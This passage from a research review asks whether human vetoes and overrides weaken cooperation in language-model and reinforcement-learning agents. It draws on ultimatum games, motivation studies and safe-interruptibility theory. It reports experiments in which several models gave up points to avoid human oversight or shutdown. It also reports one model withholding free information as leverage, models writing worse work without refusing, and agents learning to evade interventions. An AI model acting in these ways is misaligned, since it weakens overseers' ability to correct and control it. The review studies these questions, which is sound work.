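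|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 50 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B offered about 25 points more than they required. If they correctly expected other copies to accept the same minimum, fear of rejection cannot explain their offers. A model whose motives were unaffected by the veto would then give the same amount in the dictator game. If Qwen3-14B gave 70 in that game, for example, its lower offer of 50 in the ultimatum game would suggest that the veto had made it less generous. If it gave 30, the veto would have made it more generous than the risk of rejection required.

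This test assumes that the model can predict how its copies will respond, which may not be true. Gemma2-9B offered 22 as proposer but rejected essentially every offer in the fixed set as receiver, so its proposers either failed to predict the rejections or did not take them into account. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, so its proposers had no real reason to expect rejection, but they may not have predicted this.

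Bin Tareaf also changed the game so that a receiver who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing. A receiver who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Only R1-7B, the one model trained in extended reasoning, did so reliably, rejecting offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games. Two models moved their minimum acceptable offers part of the way toward 40, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Most of these models therefore responded poorly to the value of a veto, so it is risky to interpret their offers as strategic.

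Wording could also cause a difference between the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions for this game listed the two actions, and Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs were unchanged. The ultimatum game needs extra instructions to explain the veto, and this extra text could explain part of any change in giving. To rule this out, a researcher could add text of similar length to the dictator game's instructions without giving the receiver any power, and vary the wording of both games.

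Comparing results from different studies is even less reliable. Ma, in *Can machines think like humans*, found that language models' behaviour in dictator games varied greatly with the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had six models play an ultimatum game with up to five rounds, and told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. A rejected offer led to another round, and both players got nothing only if they had not agreed by the fifth, so a low first offer may just be an opening bid. Subtracting a dictator gift in one study from an ultimatum offer in the other would mix the effect of the veto with differences in models, instructions and rules.

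The benchmark's results also may not generalise to the most capable current models. All twelve models are small, and the only one with reasoning training is a compressed version of a larger system. The points were worth nothing outside the game. Forsythe and colleagues found that ultimatum game results did not replicate reliably when people played without pay, so even the human evidence gives little guidance on how players behave for imaginary stakes.

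### A receiver's veto and an overseer's veto

In the ultimatum game, a receiver who rejects an offer destroys the whole sum, including their own share. A human overseer's veto usually restores some default or makes way for another action, so the overseer may lose little or nothing by using it.

In the warehouse example, a transfer of 600 euros leaves the first firm 180 euros worse off and the second 420 euros better off. If the first firm's manager cancels the transfer, the firm keeps the 600 euros. A manager who cares only about that month's accounts would cancel every transfer, whereas a selfish receiver in the ultimatum game would accept every positive offer.

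The proposer's incentives are also reversed in the warehouse. In the ultimatum game, even a selfish proposer has a reason to give more, because a low offer risks rejection. The warehouse manager is more likely to object to a large transfer, so an agent that wants its transfers to go through has a reason to give less.

The two games also don't let any player choose whether to impose control. The rules of the ultimatum game give every receiver a veto, so the proposer cannot take it as a sign of distrust. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, people gave more when the rules imposed a minimum than when the principal chose to impose it. The difference between the ultimatum and dictator games may therefore understate how strongly people would react to someone who chose to hold a veto over them.

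The test for a hidden cost therefore has to change. In the ultimatum game, the cost can be detected only in a proposer who, without a veto, would give more than the least the receiver would accept. In the warehouse, it can be detected only in an agent that, without a veto, would transfer less than the most the manager would allow. Suppose the manager is known to approve anything up to 600 euros, and the agent paid 500 before the manager had a veto. If it now pays 300, the risk of cancellation cannot explain the drop.

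## Whether language models have motives that control could weaken

If the warehouse agent cut its payment from 500 to 300 euros even though the manager would have approved 500, its motives may have changed. In people, such a change seems to require that they see the control as a sign of distrust or a loss of freedom, mind it, and give less because of it. The controlled agents in Zurich complained of distrust and restricted choice, and they transferred less, which showed that they acted on the complaint.

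In a language model, any of these links could be missing. A model might describe a veto as distrustful, just as it could explain a character's hurt feelings in a novel, but not tend to avoid vetoes. It might avoid them when it has the choice but still transfer the same amount. It might also transfer less without minding the veto, because it takes the veto as a sign that the manager wants smaller transfers.

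"Minding" control here means only that a model will give something up to avoid it. Experiments on a model's choices cannot settle whether it feels anything.

### Autonomy, rewards and crowding out

The best-known psychological account of why control backfires is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. As *Trust Over Fear* (2026) summarises it, intrinsic motivation comes from autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice), competence (the sense of being good at something) and relatedness (the sense of connection with other people), while extrinsic motivation comes from rewards or punishments. A principal who sets a minimum out of distrust could threaten both autonomy and relatedness.

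Much of the evidence concerns rewards. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, nursery-school children who liked drawing drew pictures for a promised certificate. One to two weeks later, they spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one.

In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments of this kind. The main measure was how much people kept doing the activity once the reward had ended and they were free to do something else. Rewards that people expected for taking part, finishing or doing well lowered this by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Praise raised it by 0.33 standard deviations.

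Judy Cameron and David Pierce disputed the result. Their 1994 meta-analysis had found little harm from rewards. With Katherine Banko, they argued in 2001 that rewards reduce motivation only under limited conditions, mainly when people already enjoy the task and the reward depends little on how well they do it. They found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks. Deci and his colleagues replied that enjoyable activities are the ones in which people have intrinsic motivation to lose. The two sides disagree more about how common the harm is than about whether it occurs.

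People don't usually hand over money for enjoyment, so applying these results to the control game requires a further inference. Economists use the term "crowding out" for the broader idea that an outside incentive or constraint can weaken a person's own motive, whether that motive is interest in the task or a wish to be fair.

*Trust Over Fear* applies the theory to software agents that look for bugs. When their standing instructions expressed trust, the agents appeared to explore more, reporting fewer superficial problems but finding more hidden ones. This finding concerns the tone of instructions, not anyone's power over the agent, though it may be relevant to how a notice about a veto is worded.

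In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic motivation" means something different. Developers often add a bonus to the reward so that an agent explores unfamiliar situations. In a simple version, the agent receives

*r* + β / √*N*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *N* is the number of times the agent has been in the current situation, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A fine or a wage changes *r* and leaves the bonus as it was. It can outweigh the bonus but cannot spoil it, whereas crowding out in people means that the motive itself gets weaker.

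The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered language models free time as a possible benefit, and justified this partly by citing how well agents trained with "intrinsic" rewards perform. That performance shows that an extra reward signal can help learning, but it isn't evidence that a language model values free time.

### What models report, choose and do

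In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting from 1 to 1 billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models.

When a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, and the category of task accounted for 68% of the variation. The ratings also matched the choices models made in separate sessions. When a model was offered the same two tasks twice and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The correlation between ratings and the quality of the work, as another language model scored it, was between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked.

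These correlations compare different tasks, so they do not show that motivation improves performance. A model may both rate coding highly and do it well because its training included a lot of code.

To test for cause and effect, Nahum and colleagues placed one of ten short messages before the task. Some promised money, threatened punishment or appealed to a purpose, and others described the task as futile or meaningless. The encouraging and threatening messages raised the models' ratings, and the discouraging ones lowered them by a larger amount. The discouraging messages also consistently reduced effort and quality, while the effects of the motivating messages on the work varied between models.

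The threat of punishment, the closest of these messages to control, raised reported motivation and made models more likely to choose the task it came with. Self-determination theory would predict the opposite if the models had a need for autonomy that threats frustrated. But the models may have taken the threat as a sign of which task the user wanted done.

The message about futility could matter more for vetoes. It said that the model's effort would make no real difference and that "there is no point in trying hard". A notice that a manager may cancel the agent's transfers is a milder version of that message. If the agent put less care into its decisions after reading the notice, the cause could be discouragement rather than distrust. The futility message is also close to an instruction not to try, so the model may have reduced its effort out of obedience.

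The models also rated five aspects of their motivation: interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value. They did not rate autonomy, and Nahum and colleagues describe no message that gave anyone the power to block or replace the model's work. The study shows that models' reports of their motivation can predict some of their behaviour, but it does not test whether control lowers motivation.

### Giving up points to avoid oversight

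Mikaelson and colleagues tested more directly whether models try to avoid being controlled. A model had the goal of getting as many points as possible, and it picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Picking 3 came with a drawback, so a model that picked 2 gave up one point to avoid it. One such drawback was a period in which a human would oversee all the model's internal processes and its answers to users. The prompt gave the length of this period on a scale from 0 (no oversight) to 10 (the longest imaginable).

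Eight models each answered 50 times at every level. Besides oversight, the researchers tested shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted capabilities, and free time as a reward for picking 2. That made 48 combinations of model and consequence.

Only five of the 48 showed what the researchers count as a coherent trade-off, in which the model's choices changed substantially and steadily as the consequence grew. None of the five involved oversight or shutdown. Three involved deletion, one involved restricted capabilities, and one involved reduced computing power.

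Four of the eight models did respond clearly to oversight, shutdown or both. The shares below come from the curves that the researchers fitted to these models' choices.

| Model | Picks 3 with no oversight | Picks 3 with the longest oversight | Picks 3 with no shutdown | Picks 3 with the longest shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 34% | 70% | 0% |
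| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 7% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 66% |

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all gave up points to avoid long oversight, but they failed the coherence test, which requires that the share of choices never reverse direction across eleven levels. That test may be too strict. With 50 answers per level, chance alone can move a share by 7 percentage points or more, so a model with a steady dislike of oversight could easily fail.

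The choices also may not reflect dislike. GPT-4o usually avoided the 3 even when the prompt set the shutdown at zero, so it was probably reacting to the word rather than the consequence. Neither the points nor the oversight was real, and the prompt introduces oversight with "however", as a condition of a better score, which implies that the writer considers it unpleasant.

A model might avoid oversight because it expects to lose points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models that the current round was the last. GPT-4o then began to avoid oversight at a level of about 4 instead of 7, although it had no future points to protect. The researchers suggest that one possible explanation is a habit from training. This version had only 10 answers per level, so the size of the change is uncertain.

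There is some evidence that three of the eight models mind oversight, in the limited sense used here. But a player who gives up a point to avoid oversight lowers only their own score. In the control game, people who could no longer avoid the control responded by leaving their principal worse off.

### Preferences that do not improve the work

A model could have consistent preferences and still not act on them in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined this possibility in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or adopting different policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of further choices.

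The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry to win funding for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models that were not told about the outcomes judged which entry was better.

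If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, those entries should have won clearly more than half the time. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to make sure the tasks and judges could detect a difference in quality. Seven models and four tasks give 28 combinations.

| Entry expected to differ | Compared with | How often it won | Combinations with a clear improvement |
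|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a preferred outcome | One for a less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Written after an appeal for effort | One without the appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Written as a "world-class" expert | One by a "skilled" expert | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Written for a harmful outcome | One with no outcome at stake | 40.5% | – |

The models wrote better when the prompt asked them to, but not when better writing would lead to an outcome they preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Larger gaps between the two outcomes did not improve the writing, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

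This result qualifies Nahum and colleagues' finding that models did better work on tasks the models rated as motivating. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what the model could achieve by doing it well. When the task is constant, the model's preferences seem to make no difference to the quality of its work.

The harmful outcomes are an important exception. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject. Even after they removed outright refusals, the remaining entries were worse than those written with no outcome at stake. So a model can do poorer work because of what the work is for, without refusing it. A reaction to control would have to look much like this, because people who react to control withdraw effort without refusing to take part. But models have probably been trained heavily against harmful causes, and developers have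 no obvious reason to train them against vetoes.

Two differences limit what the main result implies for the warehouse. The models' preferences were about events in the world, not about how someone treats the model. The models also had to improve their writing, whereas the warehouse agent only has to choose a number. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect choices, such as a transfer, more than they affect effort.

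### Where a model's generosity comes from

*Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to estimate language models' motives for cooperating. Michael Kosfeld, a co-author, also designed the control game with Falk.

They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. If both cooperate, each gets 30, and if both defect, each gets 10. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 5. The table shows how often the second player cooperated.

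| Player | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% |

Unkind treatment reduced people's cooperation by about two-thirds and GPT-4's by about a quarter. GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more after a defection. If a partner's defection has so little effect even though it lowers the model's score, a mild sign of distrust would probably have even less.

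Bauer and colleagues then estimated how much weight each player gave to the other's payoff. In the model they used, a player who is ahead values an outcome at

(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff

and a player who is behind uses a different weight, σ, in place of ρ. After the other has cooperated, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 50 − 45ρ, so the player cooperates if ρ is at least 4/9. After a defection, cooperating is worth 5 + 45σ and defecting is worth 10, so σ must be at least 1/9. GPT-4 cooperated in both cases, and so met both conditions, in 64% of its runs, compared with 9% of people.

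When each player's stated expectations are taken into account, this model could explain 97% of GPT-4's runs, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79.2% of people's. It also fitted 72.5% of randomly generated answers, so only the result for GPT-4 is impressive. The formula includes the two payoffs but not the other player's intentions, so a player who really followed it would never resent a minimum or a veto. According to the paper, the models probably acquired this concern for others from human input during training, but it did not test this. Both models are now several generations old.

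In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

The researchers compared the model's internal activity under these two prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many simpler features. Some of these features correspond to recognisable ideas such as "equal" or "minimal". The researchers selected the 2,048 features (about 0.02% of the total) that best distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one.

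Replacing the activity of these features with values from the other prompt moved the model's gifts in the expected direction. Most of the effect came from about 330 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning. Under the generous prompt, changing only these features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen unclassified features. Features connected with positive or negative feelings had little effect.

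The researchers then combined the features into a single adjustment and applied it in other games with no persona in the prompt. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they pushed the model towards generosity, and fell to 2.8% when they pushed it away from generosity. Contributions in a public-goods game also rose and fell with the adjustment. Answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did not simply make the model choose larger numbers.

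Llama's giving therefore depends partly on internal activity that is shared across several games and that a prompt could, in principle, reduce. One word was enough to halve its gifts. But Zhang and colleagues found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the features may represent the role it was told to play rather than a lasting motive. Nobody appears to have tested whether a notice about a minimum or a veto changes the features' activity.

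### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents can cooperate poorly even when control has not weakened their motives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which neither self-interest nor control gives an agent a reason to refuse to help. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each copy has tasks that require four pieces of information, which other copies may hold. A copy that sends information keeps it and loses nothing, and the instructions tell every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

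If every copy asks for what it needs, answers requests and submits finished tasks, the group completes about 204 tasks. The table gives results for five of the eight models as a share of that number. The researchers also ran versions in which a program either made all the requests or answered them all.

| Model | Normal game | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests | Change in tasks completed with a bonus for sharing |
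|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | −4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +1.1% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when a program answered its requests, so it understood how to play, but it did badly when it had to answer requests itself. In 39.3% of its private notes, it wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece a "great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote like this. The evidence for o3-mini is less clear, because it sent about 95 pieces for every 100 requests in the normal game. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

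No one in this game could veto, fine or restrict the agents, so o3's refusal to help was not a reaction to being controlled. The model seems to have treated an exchange of free information as a negotiation. If a manager had been able to veto the actions of an agent like this, an observer might easily have blamed the veto for the refusal.

The bonus for sharing also allows a rough test of crowding out. It paid a sender 1,000 dollars in the game's money for each piece, a tenth of the value of a finished task. The bonus raised the number of tasks o3's group completed from about 34 to about 100, the opposite of what crowding out would produce, but o3 had shared little before, so there was little to crowd out. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better tests because they already shared readily. Gemini's result hardly changed, and Claude's fell slightly, within the range of chance. These results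 give no sign that paying a model to help makes it less willing, although a bonus is a much gentler form of influence than a veto.

### Imitated resentment, or no autonomy to offend

A language model may react to control as people can, by cooperating less, whether or not it feels anything. But training for helpfulness may have left it with no wish for autonomy, in which case control would not provoke this reaction.

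If models imitate people, their reactions to control should depend on the same details as people's reactions. A veto that a manager imposes on one agent should reduce its transfers more than a rule for all agents, and an explanation that expresses suspicion should reduce them more than a neutral one. The effect should be stronger when the prompt casts the model as an employee, and easiest to find in models with little training beyond text prediction.

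Some of the evidence fits this. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of other people and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. The models also rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter as high, which participants expected of humans but not of AI. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn human motivation from general text and pick up expectations about AI in later training, though they did not compare these stages.

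If helpfulness training removes the motive, a model should transfer the same amount with or without a veto, as long as the manager would approve it. It should not matter who imposed the veto or why. The model's transfers could still change if it inferred something about the manager's wishes from the notice. For example, a helpful agent might respond to a minimum of 50 euros by paying about 50, because it assumes the manager wants that amount. This drop would look exactly like the hidden cost seen in humans. Unlike a drop caused by resentment, it should disappear if the manager also said that larger payments were welcome.

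GPT-4's readiness to cooperate after a defection fits this account better than it fits imitation, as does the higher motivation that models reported under threat. So does the behaviour of Malenfant's Fable, which helped another agent at a loss to itself almost every time, though no one had power over it. The aversion to oversight in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain this way, unless the models were only responding to how the prompt presented oversight.

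Both accounts may be right, but about different models or about the same model in different roles. Llama gave half as much when the prompt called it selfish, so a prompt that cast a model as a mistrusted employee might make it act resentfully even if it otherwise doesn't.

The evidence for all three links is weak, and it is weakest for the last. No study here tests whether models read control as distrust, but they probably could, because they have learned from a great deal of writing in which people do. A few models gave up points to avoid oversight, which is limited evidence that they mind it. As for whether minding control leads models to give less, Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect of preferences on behaviour and found none in any of their 28 combinations. No experiment has shown a model making others worse off because someone controlled it.

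## What override does to an agent that learns from reward

Human control may make people less cooperative by weakening their goodwill. It can also make a reinforcement learner less cooperative, even if the learner has no such motives, because a human who changes what follows an action also changes what the agent learns from it. The agent may cooperate less simply because it never learned that cooperating brings more reward.

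### A repeated game with an unseen override

Suppose an agent plays the same game with the same partner round after round. While both cooperate, the agent earns 3 a round. If it defects, meaning that it takes advantage of the partner, it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. The agent values each round at 0.9 times the one before, so its two totals are

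cooperating: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30
defecting: 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

Cooperating is worth 16 more. A learner that tries both will discover this, because the partner's reaction makes defection costly.

Now let a human turn each attempted defection into cooperation with probability *q*. The partner sees only the cooperation. An agent that keeps trying to defect earns 3 whenever the human steps in, and 14 in total from the round in which a defection finally gets through. If *W* is the value of this plan, then

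*W* = *q*(3 + 0.9*W*) + 14(1 − *q*)

which gives

*W* = (3*q* + 14(1 − *q*)) / (1 − 0.9*q*)

Subtracting this from 30 gives the advantage of cooperating, 16(1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.9*q*).

| Chance of override | Value of trying to defect | Advantage of cooperating | Average attempts before a defection gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 8.4 | 10 |
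| 0.99 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | never |

When the human overrides an attempt to defect, the partner is protected, but the agent is also spared the partner's reaction. As long as *q* is below 1, an agent that calculated perfectly would still cooperate. A learner has to estimate from experience how much more cooperation earns than defection, and the override makes that difference smaller and rarer to encounter. At *q* = 1, trying to defect earns as much as cooperating, so the reward doesn't favour cooperation. If the human later stops stepping in, the agent may defect at the first opportunity and end up with 14 instead of 30.

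An observer who looked only at outcomes would miss this, because the more often the human steps in, the more cooperation the partner receives, even if the agent tries to defect every time.

In the warehouse, the manager is more likely to cancel a generous transfer than to increase a small one. To model this, let the human turn an attempt to cooperate into a defection with probability *q*, and let the partner respond as if the agent had chosen to defect. Trying to cooperate is then worth

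(3(1 − *q*) + 14*q*) / (1 − 0.9(1 − *q*))

while defecting is still worth 14. If the human blocks one cooperative move in ten, the advantage of cooperating falls from 16 to 7.6. At one in two, it is only 1.5. Blocking a tenth of the agent's cooperative moves therefore does slightly more damage than correcting nine-tenths of its defections. A partner who forgave an occasional defection would reduce the damage.

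### Adding a penalty

One remedy is to deduct a penalty *c* from the agent's reward each time the human corrects an attempted defection. The advantage of cooperating then becomes

(16(1 − *q*) + *cq*) / (1 − 0.9*q*)

With a penalty of 1, the advantage is 10 even if the human corrects every defection. With a penalty of 1.6, the advantage is 16 whatever the value of *q*. A penalty of 1.6 in every round adds up to 16, exactly what the agent would have lost through the partner's reaction.

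Robotics researchers use similar penalties. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a method by Saunders and co-authors in which a human cancels dangerous actions and the agent loses reward for attempting them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that treats the start of any human intervention as a negative reward.

An agent can learn to avoid interventions without learning to do the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with a supervisor who stepped in when it descended too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

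Their mathematical analysis explains when this happens. An agent can learn the whole task from the penalty if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best behaviour, because only one way of acting then avoids intervention. But if the supervisor blocks only a single bad action, many good and bad ways of acting avoid intervention, and the agent can't learn from the penalty which are good. Pronovost and colleagues' own method also penalises interventions, but it keeps the agent's behaviour close to what it was before this training, and the lander trained this way completed its task.

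Suppose the warehouse manager raises every transfer below 300 euros to 300 and the agent loses reward each time. Transfers of 300 and 600 both avoid the penalty. If the agent also earns reward for the money its own firm keeps, and training includes too little of the other firm's response to outweigh that reward, it will learn to transfer 300. An agent that used to transfer 450 would then drop to the minimum, as some people do, but without inferring anything from the manager's decision.

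### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Whether an override changes what an agent learns also depends on the learning algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside or 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a human shuts down the robot outside and brings it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying a box to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

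Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning the behavior that would be best without them. They developed the idea so that agents would not learn to resist or seek interruptions, but it also describes an agent that stays cooperative despite being overridden during training.

They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to a new situation, they move its estimate towards

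*r* + 0.9 × (value of a next action)

if future rewards count for 0.9 as much. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whatever the agent really does next. Sarsa uses the action that really follows, including one that a human has imposed. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so if it uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) in place of the imposed one.

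The proof requires the agent to try every action in every situation repeatedly, which is impossible if a human always prevents one of them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, but fewer as training goes on. Under one schedule that satisfies their conditions, it would still ignore about 7% of them after a million steps. In the repeated game, a perfectly reliable override (*q* = 1) creates this problem because the agent never experiences a defection.

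Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, from a supervisor's override to damaged hardware. They found that evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, fully account for such changes. Q-learning learns as though its chosen actions always took effect.

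In one of their experiments, an agent walks across a small grid towards a goal and can drink whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning headed for the whisky, while those trained with evolution strategies or ordinary Sarsa avoided it. Ignoring changes to its actions is a fault in an agent here, but an advantage when a supervisor makes the changes, because an agent that takes overrides into account can learn to avoid them.

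### Crediting the attempted or the executed action

Langlois and Everitt also point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the moves the agent attempted rather than the ones it made. The same choice arises in the repeated game. When the agent tries to defect and the human makes it cooperate, the algorithm can credit the resulting reward to defecting or to cooperating.

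If Q-learning credits the attempted action, it learns that an attempt to defect is worth 14 when the human does not step in and 30 when the human does, because the agent can then go on cooperating. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 16(1 − *q*). If Q-learning credits the executed action, it learns the value of defection only from defections the human did not stop, which are always worth 14.

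| Chance of override | Advantage of cooperating, attempted action credited | Advantage of cooperating, executed action credited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | never learned |

Crediting the attempted action reduces the advantage faster than in the earlier calculation, because a single attempt is less likely to provoke the partner than a plan of repeated attempts. A penalty still helps, but it must now be 16 per override, instead of 1.6, to restore the full advantage.

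Crediting the executed action preserves the advantage as long as some defections get through. If none do, the agent's estimate of defection's value never changes. An agent that started with too high an estimate would try to defect in every round despite the human's corrections.

The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action when a safety module blocks or changes what an agent does. If the warehouse agent used Q-learning this way, it would keep offering transfers as though the manager had no veto. With Sarsa, it would account for future cancellations. If the manager cancelled one transfer in ten and the partner reacted as before, the Sarsa agent would estimate the advantage of cooperating at 8.4 instead of 16.

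These results are harder to apply to language models. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which make an output more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it. If a human replaces the model's transfer before it takes effect and developers don't correct for this, training still credits the reward to the model's original output. That resembles crediting the attempted action, the case where override weakens learning most. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, including policy gradients, could easily be made safely interruptible.

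### When the partner is also learning

An override on one agent can also change what another agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes takes control to brake, and the car behind learns from this, although its own driving is never interrupted.

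The paper proves the point with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent would choose 0 in 90% of rounds, but its overseer makes it choose 1 in half of all rounds, picked at random. The second agent then chooses 0 in only 45% of rounds. The first agent sees only its own choices and rewards, so it learns that choosing 1 earns the reward more often than choosing 0. Without the overseer, it would have learned the opposite. Giving each agent a safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this, because the first agent cannot tell when the overseer has interrupted the second.

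The problem largely disappears if each agent can see what the others did and learns the value of each combination of choices. The first agent then learns that matching on 0 earns the same reward as before, and that the second agent chose 0 less often. If agents can see only their own actions, designers can tell them when an interruption has occurred and leave those rounds out of their training. The paper proves that this works under its assumptions, although Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted experience can bias what an agent learns.

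Even these solutions may not protect cooperation. According to the paper, when agents could settle into more than one stable pattern, interruptions can make one more likely by giving the agents more experience of it. Many repeated games have at least two such patterns, one in which both players cooperate and another in which neither does.

In the warehouse, the other firm's agent may learn from the first manager's vetoes. If transfers keep failing to arrive, that agent's own contributions will bring it little in return, and it may reduce them even though its own manager never intervenes. Marking cancelled transfers as cancelled would let developers distinguish them from refusals and leave those rounds out of the agent's training.

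These three theoretical papers predate today's language-model agents. Their main proofs assume that an agent can store a separate value for each action in each situation, which is feasible in a small game but not for an agent that negotiates in ordinary language. The 2017 paper lists neural networks as future work.

### Overrides after training has ended

An override can affect an agent's later behaviour even if the agent has stopped learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drone flights by agents that keep a running memory of what they have observed. A supervisor sometimes took over the steering and then handed it back. During the takeover, the agent's memory kept updating, but from a flight path the agent had not chosen.

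After these takeovers, the memory contained less usable information about the task, and collisions were more likely. Conrad and colleagues designed three kinds of memory that account for the interruption. The best one reduced collisions after a takeover by 74% compared with the standard design, and did no worse when nobody interrupted.

The drone had no partner, so the experiment does not measure cooperativeness. It does show that an override can disrupt an agent's later decisions without changing its reward or learned parameters. Something similar could happen to a language model if its record of past rounds lists transfers of zero without mentioning that the manager cancelled the original transfers. The model might keep transferring nothing, as if it had chosen zero itself.

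### An agent that foresees the veto

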